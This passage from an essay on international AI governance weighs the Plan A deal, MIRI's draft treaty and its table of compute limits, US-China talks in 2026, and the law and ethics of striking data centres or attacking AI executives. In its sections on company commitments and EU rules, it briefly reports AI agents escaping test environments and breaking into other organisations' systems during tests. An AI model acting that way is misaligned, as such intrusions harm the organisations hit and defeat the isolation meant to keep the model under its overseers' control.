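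Plan A also includes a threat. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* mentions "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction" as one method for keeping AI progress reversible. The name deliberately recalls nuclear deterrence, and the idea partly resembles MAIM, except that the two governments would have agreed on the rules beforehand.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks Plan A solves the wrong problem. Inspectors can count each side's chips, but they can't settle who keeps the lead, who sets the ceiling or who gets the profits. Plan A would attract China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, and Washington would probably refuse for those reasons. If the deal preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment.

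Suppose that in the game America is so far ahead that, leaving aside catastrophe, a race is worth 3.2 to it and 0.8 to China. At *r* = 20%, these values fall to about 2.6 and 0.6, so both countries would still prefer a deal worth 3 to each. But if letting China catch up made the deal worth only 2 to America, America would sign only if it put *r* above 37.5%. Friedman is therefore right that common danger doesn't guarantee an agreement, but enough danger can make the leading country accept poor terms. America might sign at a lower *r* if the agreement slowed both countries while preserving part of its lead, though China would have to accept those terms too.

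The scenario simply assumes that America is wise while its rivals act in their own interests. One reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought this was the scenario's weakest part. The reader argued that a deal with China would make sense to politicians only if they accepted that there was a race to superintelligence, and that they would then probably take over the AI companies rather than leave such a dangerous technology in private hands.

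### A convention at the threshold

In *Idea*, William MacAskill (2026), a philosopher who writes for the research organisation Forethought, proposes defining in advance a threshold for the start of an intelligence explosion. Technical tests would define the threshold, and a panel of experts would confirm when AI had crossed it. The United States would then pause frontier development for one month and call an international convention. Besides alignment, delegates might have to decide how to preserve democracy once machines do the work of soldiers and police, who may claim resources in space, and what people owe to AIs that might have feelings.

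The threshold has to come before a catastrophe, but late enough for AI to help the delegates think. A one-month pause requires far less of the leader than Plan A does, and a country several months ahead could pause that long and still keep a lead, without having to trust anyone.

A month is short for such an agenda. The conference that wrote the United Nations Charter in 1945 took two months, even though the great powers had negotiated much of the text beforehand. The panel would also have trouble deciding when to call the convention. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and produced only a rough estimate of how much progress there had accelerated. Both problems are reasons to draft the terms and give the experts continuous access to the companies before the threshold is reached.

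### MIRI's four scenarios

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. Both work for MIRI and share Yudkowsky's pessimism about alignment. They would prefer countries to first build an "off switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions needed to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, and later use it to halt frontier development, perhaps for decades.

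The alternatives are an American national project that tries to control AI worldwide, a light-touch approach that leaves companies mostly alone, and a stand-off in which countries threaten to sabotage one another. Barnett and Scher rate the risks as follows:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government or values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
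| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are judgements, and someone who thought alignment was easy would rate the first column quite differently. The table also leaves out how likely each scenario is to work. Barnett and Scher admit that a halt would be difficult to achieve and isn't a complete strategy. If governments attempted a halt and failed, they would end up in one of the other scenarios, possibly with less trust than before.

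Their case for building the off switch is stronger than their case for using it. A government that doubts the danger might still want to be able to stop AI development if it turned out to be wrong, and the same monitoring would help against terrorists. But a system that could find and control every large collection of chips would also be a powerful tool for a repressive government, which may be part of the reason their favourite scenario is rated only "medium" in the last column.

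Barnett and Scher see no credible way for the light-touch approach to last, because they expect governments to become more involved as AI gains military and economic importance. Events in 2026 fit that expectation, but governments have so far intervened much less than an off switch would require.

### What the United States and China have agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI safeguards in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). The two countries made more progress in September. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes talks between the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, which China's commerce ministry called the countries' first dialogue on AI. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents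 that affected national security.

Trump and Xi agreed at their Washington summit to set up an AI safety channel and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in November Bessent said a new dialogue on superintelligence would also cover ways of testing advanced models. Public statements still didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

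At their next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Bessent described this as a rule against starting any major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The agreement might reduce the risk of accidental war, but it does not limit the development of superintelligence. Earlier that week, the American government had tightened its chip controls again, extending them to overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power.

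Trump and Xi want different things from the talks, at least in public. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that America rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen Trump again warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for cooperation to keep the technology under human control. Xi has other reasons to sound cooperative. China wants looser chip controls, and in July it launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, whose 29 member countries include no major Western democracies.

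Some of the companies are asking for more than their government is. Roytburg reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged the UN Security Council to start with agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then develop ways to verify commitments. Sam Altman told the Council that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again. Smaller companies have reason to be wary of a system of extensive testing, which only a few rich developers could easily afford. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face said his staff had tried to use closed American models to defend against OpenAI's agents, but the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese model instead.

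The think tank IFP wants American officials to use the dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines for rapid AI progress and prepare verification measures. This would be a modest step towards Plan A, and the governments could take it without first deciding who keeps the lead.

### Domestic rules and company promises

On 29 September 2026, leading American AI companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Auditors might catch lapses in isolation like those that let AI agents get out of their test environments in 2026.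 But companies can leave the accord, and the announced commitments don't limit how capable a model may become.

The European Union has stronger powers over companies. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in Europe, and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, over the agents that broke into other organisations' systems during tests.

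Some lawyers argue that the law's exemption for research covers such tests. If they're right, it could also cover an intelligence recursion, which would begin as research inside a company, perhaps with models that it never sold. The law also exempts military uses, and a government building AI for its armed forces would not need European customers anyway. A company could avoid the law by giving up its customers in Europe.

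### Could any of this restrain a determined state?

A sceptic can fairly point out that nothing now in force would stop a government that had decided to build superintelligence. The alert channel depends on each country to report its own accidents, and a government would be least willing to report one that revealed a secret project. The Shenzhen agreement covers how armed forces use AI, not what developers build. The White House accord is voluntary, and European fines apply to companies, not governments. The Baruch Plan would have bound every country, but it failed because the country that most needed restraining could reject it.

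Sabotage would also struggle to meet the standard this objection sets, since even extensive strikes would probably only delay a determined country. Agreements may do more good with a government that is still deciding whether to race, as China's may be. China might race only because it expects America to, and inspections could give it evidence that America isn't racing. Countries need much less trust in each other when they can detect cheating, so even imperfect inspections would be valuable.

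An alert channel could also keep a government from mistaking an accident for an attack. If agents like those that broke into Hugging Face got into a Chinese laboratory, a prompt and credible warning might persuade Beijing that the intrusion was accidental. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline, which placed no restrictions on either side, and less than two months later they signed the test ban. The hotline may not have caused the treaty, but it shows that rivals can start with a small agreement.

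An alert channel doesn't require either side to give up anything. Governments would have to give up much more to accept inspections or a limit on capability, and they would want to know beforehand what would happen to a country that broke the rules. Neither the September channel nor the Shenzhen agreement, as publicly described, includes any penalty.

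## Who, if anyone, would be entitled to use force?

A treaty on AI could punish violations with anything from trade sanctions to an air strike, but someone would need the right to order the strike. A frightened government might claim that right without a treaty, and so might a private citizen. Such an attack might be illegal but still morally justified, because it might prevent a disaster.

### A state acting alone

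Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. In the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, the lawyers Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen list three exceptions: consent by the other state, authorisation by the Security Council, and self-defence against an actual or imminent armed attack. The last exception rests on Article 51, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs".

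Many lawyers judge imminence by a test named after the *Caroline*, an American steamer that carried supplies to rebels in Canada. In 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River and burned the ship, and at least one American died. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A rival's half-finished AI falls well short of that standard, because a government that has spent months studying satellite pictures of a data centre has had time to deliberate.

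Some lawyers would relax the test and let a state act in the last period when it could still defend itself, even if the attack would come much later. That version suits a fast intelligence recursion better, but it still requires an enemy who has decided to attack. A company trying to build a better model than its competitors has not decided to attack anyone, and usually neither has its government. Corn and Jensen conclude that China's AI development is extremely unlikely to count as an imminent armed attack on the United States, so the United States could not invoke self-defence against it.

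Most lawyers reject preventive self-defence altogether. Any government can say it fears what a rival may do in five years, and the rival can then cite that threat as a reason to attack first. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor in 1981. In 2004 a panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General wrote, "Allowing one to so act is to allow all," and advised governments with good evidence of a distant threat to take that evidence to the Council. But a government worried about American or Chinese AI would get little from the Council, because both countries have a veto there.

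Loss of control fits the law of self-defence even less well, since an accident isn't an armed attack, even if it kills many people. A state might instead plead necessity, which can excuse an otherwise illegal act if it is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. In a 1997 case about a dam on the Danube, the International Court of Justice said that a distant peril could count as imminent if it was certain enough. A government with proof that a foreign project would escape its makers' control could therefore have an argument for hacking the project. But necessity does not excuse aggression, so it would probably not cover bombing the project.

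A state acting alone has the most legal freedom when it uses hacking. Corn and Jensen think that "data poisoning", in which a saboteur corrupts the material a rival uses to train its AI, is unlikely to amount to a use of force. An operation that wrecked machines, as Stuxnet did, would be more likely to count as one. Many people argue that Stuxnet was a use of force, although no state has formally said so.

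Below that level, a state must still respect the rule against intervention, which forbids coercing another state in matters that state is entitled to decide for itself. Corn and Jensen say that the intended outcome matters. Sabotage meant to dictate the victim's policy, or to deprive it of a protected right, may be illegal, while sabotage that merely slows the work down may break no rule. They don't recommend such sabotage, but they find no rule of international law that forbids it in every case.

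MAIM's milder steps are meant to show a rival that it must stop, which makes them look more coercive than secret sabotage that the rival blames on its own engineers. The law may therefore treat unexplained sabotage more leniently, even though telling the rival the reason for it might do more to prevent a war.

### Data centres that serve both civilians and soldiers

If a war is already under way, a separate body of law governs what each side may attack, whoever started it. According to Schmitt (2026), in *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, civilian infrastructure becomes a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage.

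Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed that the Amazon sites they hit in the Gulf supported "the enemy's military and intelligence activities" (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, *In the Line of Fire*, 2026). Vincent Boulanin, a researcher on military AI quoted by Euronews (2026), thought it very likely that the target was purely civilian and the attack therefore unlawful. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) accepts that a data centre could be a military objective if it processes military intelligence or helps to choose targets, but doesn't find enough in the public record to show that these strikes were lawful.

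Under the dominant legal view, the whole of a building that civilians share with an army can become a military objective once it makes an effective contribution to military action, as the lawyer León Castellanos-Jankiewicz told The Intercept (2026). The attacker must still take precautions and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. If the same servers store a hospital's records and an army's maps, the attacker has to count harm to the patients as civilian harm.

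*Data Centers at War* (Klonowska and Schmitt, 2026) points out that peacetime decisions about where to put data centres and how to protect them may determine the risks civilians face in a war. An American developer that sells its models to both hospitals and the Pentagon could reduce those risks by serving the two from different data centres, though it would lose some of the savings that make cloud computing attractive.

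Under this test, a data centre that analyses today's drone footage is a clearer target than one training a model meant to be superintelligent, even if that model might dominate the world in two years. The law considers an object's purpose, meaning its intended future use, so a data centre that an army was building to control weapons might qualify before it opened. But the military advantage from attacking it must be definite in the circumstances at the time, and nobody knows what an unfinished model will be able to do.

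Russia and Ukraine have both attacked data centres, and lawyers will have more such cases to argue about. *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines how the two countries justify these attacks, which took place within a war. *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum* (Lubin, 2025) argues that the law covers how states start and fight wars but neglects how they prepare for them in peacetime. A government alarmed by a rival's AI research therefore has few rules to appeal to before fighting starts.

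### Can a bid for dominance be an act of war?

Rehman and colleagues called the threat to sabotage AI projects "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this mistakes self-defence for aggression. They argue that the country seeking total dominance is behaving coercively, and that its bid can be considered an act of war. In their view, a rival that threatens sabotage is only trying to preserve some balance of power, which is proportionate when superintelligence might neutralise the nuclear deterrent that protects everyone else.

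This doesn't work as law. Under the UN Charter, the right of self-defence depends on an armed attack, and building a weapon isn't one, even if the weapon would be decisive. The prospect of an American nuclear monopoly in 1945 did not give the Soviet Union the right to bomb Los Alamos. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the only limits on how heavily a state may arm itself are those it has accepted. The Court added in 1996 that if a use of force would be illegal, so is the threat of it. A public promise to bomb a rival's data centre could therefore break the Charter even if it was never carried out.

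Rehman and colleagues' word "coercive" is also close to the legal test for intervention. A threat meant to make another country abandon its research policy is an attempt to coerce it, whatever the motive.

Hendrycks and Khoja's moral argument is stronger than their legal one. Coercion is sometimes justified, as when a policeman arrests a burglar. If a government announced that it would use superintelligence to conquer its neighbours, they could reasonably sabotage the project first. But a real project is unlikely to announce such a plan. The American companies say they want to cure diseases and sell software, and some of their staff are probably as afraid of a dictatorship as anyone in Beijing. In a race between two countries, each could also call the other's project an act of war and its own sabotage self-defence, so the principle is a poor guide to which of them is in the right.

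TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which makes a similar case for deterrence, predicts that Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin would not stand idly by if an American monopoly on power were imminent. That may well be true, but being likely to attack doesn't give a leader the right to do so.

### Could an illegal attack be just?

Philosophers in the just-war tradition hold that an attack is justified only if it has a just cause, it is a last resort, its harm is proportionate to the good it would do, and it has a reasonable chance of success.

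Preventing conquest or human extinction is clearly a just cause if the danger is real. Staying ahead in a commercial race is not, and neither is protecting one's own monopoly on AI, the motive Burdette and Demelash think is most likely to start a war. A government that wanted to build the same system would also have trouble arguing that nobody could be trusted with it.

Judging whether a strike is proportionate requires counting the harm to everyone, whereas the calculation for preventive war counts only the attacking government's own losses. Suppose a strike would prevent an expected 12 units of harm to the attacker, but would cause 8 units of harm to the attacker and 15 to people elsewhere. The attacker would be better off striking, but the strike would cause 23 units of harm in total, almost twice what it prevented.

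The fear of losing control changes this calculation, because the attack might also save people in the country it hits. Cutting the chance of human extinction by one percentage point would save about 80 million lives on average. If the strike carried a 3% risk of a nuclear war that killed a billion people, it would kill 30 million people on average. To save that many, it would have to lower the chance of extinction by almost 0.4 percentage points, and by more if one counts the other deaths it caused. Nobody can measure a strike's effect on extinction risk that precisely, so officials could easily choose an estimate that supported whatever they already wanted to do.

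The just-war conditions of last resort and chance of success conflict here. Strikes would cause the longest delays if they came early, when governments could still try negotiation, inspections or an embargo. A just-war theorist could answer that last resort requires trying only the alternatives that have a decent chance of working. In December 2026, that still leaves many options to try, since the American and Chinese governments have barely begun to talk about testing models, let alone about limits.

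Strikes mostly buy time, so they would be worthwhile only if people used that time to make AI safer or reach an agreement. A lone attacker would have trouble doing either with a country it had just bombed, which is another reason to doubt that it would succeed. A coalition's main moral advantage is that it could decide beforehand how to use the delay.

### Yudkowsky's article in TIME

The best-known call for such a coalition is Eliezer Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in TIME. An open letter had just called on AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky didn't sign it, because he thought six months was far too short to prevent the extinction he expected.

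He called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. States would track every graphics processor sold and cap the computing power used in training, lowering the cap as methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of processors, the participating states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted allied nuclear powers to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange and to prioritize preventing extinction by AI over preventing a full nuclear war.

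Vice reported this under a headline saying he considered nuclear war preferable to developing advanced AI. Others accused him of calling for violence or for nuclear strikes. He answered in two addenda. In one he wrote that the article had never proposed using nuclear weapons, and that he still supported the taboo against using them first. He wanted governments to accept the risk that the other country would retaliate with nuclear weapons after a conventional strike. He added that alliances should say in advance what they would fight over, and blamed both world wars on a lack of such clarity.

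The correction is fair, but the Vice headline had some basis, because Yudkowsky did rank extinction by AI as worse than nuclear war. Almost anyone who believed those were the only options would agree with him. Most of his critics don't believe those are the only options, or doubt that bombing would help.

In the other addendum, he distinguished lawful from unlawful force. He argued that all laws ultimately rest on force and that writers who favour a law should be honest about that. Even so, shooting a city councillor who is enforcing a bad planning rule is harmful, and the gunman would be misusing language if he called the councillor violent. He thought that people who described his call for a treaty as a call for violence might encourage real terrorism.

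His distinction is sound for countries that sign but weaker for the countries he most wanted to threaten, because a group of states can't bind a state to rules it never accepted. He conceded that most agreements bind only their signatories and that his proposal would be extraordinary. He cited as a precedent the attack on Osirak, which the Security Council had condemned. He didn't expect governments to adopt the policy and called it a horrible last resort.

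### MIRI's draft agreement

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares repeated the warning in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That November, their colleagues at MIRI published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which writes the idea out as a treaty. The treaty would probably last for decades, until researchers had a record of solving alignment problems.

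The main limits apply to the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses in training:

| Size of training run | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100 chips at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No permission needed | Up to 15 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Inspectors must approve the run, and developers may use only listed methods | 15 days to 4 years |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | More than 4 years |

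The limit for further training of an existing model would be lower, at 10²³. DeepSeek's R1 took about four times the main limit, so the treaty would forbid training another model on that scale. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored building. The drafters chose such a small number so that someone with the largest legal private cluster would need about four years to finish a banned run (see the last column of the table).

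America and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which other powers could join later. Training runs in the middle band would need written approval from one American and one Chinese inspector, both on site. A government that suspected a hidden site could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 of these inspections a year. The treaty would also protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum, since engineers who are afraid to speak out may know about activity that satellites can't detect.

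The Council can approve a challenge inspection only by consensus, so America or China could block an inspection of itself. The other would then have to rely on its own spies, as it does now. The treaty would constrain a medium-sized country much more reliably than the two countries most likely to build superintelligence.

If the Council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, require the violator to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". These include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes. Except in emergencies, governments would first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. An attacker would have to say publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop. It could not use the attack to seize land or change a government, and the other members would promise not to retaliate.

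A single member could take Protective Actions without the Council's permission. The Council would review them afterwards, but because its decisions require consensus, America or China could apparently veto criticism of its own attack. *Article XII*, on the book's companion website, If Anyone Builds It, is similar but would make the Council report to a conference of all the members. That wouldn't stop a bad attack either, but the attacker would at least have to defend it to the other members.

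The draft also settles the question of intent by definition, treating any unauthorised AI development that breaks the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Inspectors would not have to determine what a developer intended, which is an advantage over MAIM. But a university that secretly trained a translation model slightly over the limit would also count as trying to build superintelligence. The requirement that attacks be necessary and proportionate should protect the university, provided that the attacker interprets the requirement sensibly.

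### Countries that never signed

Members could give each other a legal basis for these attacks, because consent is one of the exceptions to the ban on force. The African Union's founding treaty offers some precedent, since it lets the Union intervene in a member state to stop genocide and other grave crimes. Lawyers disagree about whether a government can still withdraw its consent after an attack has been launched.

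A treaty can't create obligations for a country that hasn't consented to it. Members could lawfully refuse to sell such a country AI chips or the machines that make them, which would be enough to stop most countries. The draft also permits Protective Actions against non-members, citing Article 51 and saying that the speed and scale of the danger may require pre-emptive self-defence. Most lawyers reject that argument when a single state makes it, and having thirty states make it together doesn't make it valid.

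The Security Council could solve the problem by ordering every country to obey the limits. In 2004 it required all states, including those that had not signed the relevant treaties, to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. If America and China led the coalition, they would need only to win enough votes from the other members and avoid a veto by Russia, Britain or France. Bombing a data centre in Pakistan or Brazil could then be legal, but Russia would veto any resolution that allowed bombing one on its own territory.

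*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that international law already obliges states to regulate AI, partly because human rights treaties require them to protect life and take precautions against threats to it. If that is right, a country could not escape every duty by refusing to sign an AI treaty. But a breach would normally entitle other states to complain, sue or impose sanctions, not to attack, just as a government's failure to regulate dangerous chemical plants does not entitle its neighbours to bomb them.

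Taiwan makes most of the best AI chips, but it probably couldn't sign the agreement because many governments don't recognise it as a state. The drafters suggest that it could instead declare itself bound and admit inspectors, as it does for its nuclear facilities.

A coalition might still decide to break the law. If governments as different as America, China, India and Brazil had all examined the evidence and agreed that a project was about to kill everyone, their agreement would be some protection against error and self-interest. They would have a much better moral case than one government acting on suspicion of its rival. But they would also set a precedent that later coalitions could cite to justify acting on weaker evidence.

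### Private violence

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a man from Texas. Investigators suspected he might have had help, because an unidentified young woman had phoned his hotel two days earlier to request a late checkout for him (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). At a court appearance that July, the judge scheduled his preliminary hearing and information about his mental health came out (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*).

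Earlier, in November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat from a former member of Stop AI, a protest group that blockades AI companies. The group said he had renounced non-violence and assaulted another member, and that it had expelled him and warned the police. That was the right response, and a practical one, because the people around a potential attacker are often the first to notice that he has changed.

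Even if governments may bomb a data centre to save humanity, it doesn't follow that a private person who believes AI will kill everyone may burn down a house. He fails several just-war tests. He has no public authority, nobody has checked his evidence, and in a country with elections, courts and a free press, violence is nowhere near a last resort. Even in wartime, soldiers may not target a data centre's staff merely because they work there, so a private attacker who did so would be claiming a right that the law denies to an army. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), notes that civilians lose their protection only if they take a direct part in hostilities.

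Violence would also fail. MIRI's draft estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Killing one of those few hundred would remove less than 1% of them, and the company would still have its weights, code and chips. Other companies would continue their work. The surviving researchers would probably work in greater secrecy and under armed guard, and legislators would become less willing to be seen agreeing with the attacker.

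He might reply that even a tiny chance of saving everyone outweighs one death. But an attack also has a chance of making extinction more likely, for example by discrediting the people trying to negotiate a treaty. When both chances are tiny and one is probably larger, he has to weigh them against each other.

Errors of judgement are also much more dangerous among private citizens than among governments, because far more people could act on them. If a million people feared extinction by AI and only one in 100,000 concluded that killing was justified, there would be ten attackers, each acting against the judgement of almost everyone who shared their fear.

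Yudkowsky's distinction between lawful and unlawful force leads to the same conclusion, although he doesn't treat it as absolute. He allows that one can make a case for John Brown, who led an armed raid in 1859 to free American slaves. But Brown could see the people he was trying to free, whereas someone who attacks an AI researcher acts on a forecast, and the researcher may be working to prevent it from coming true.
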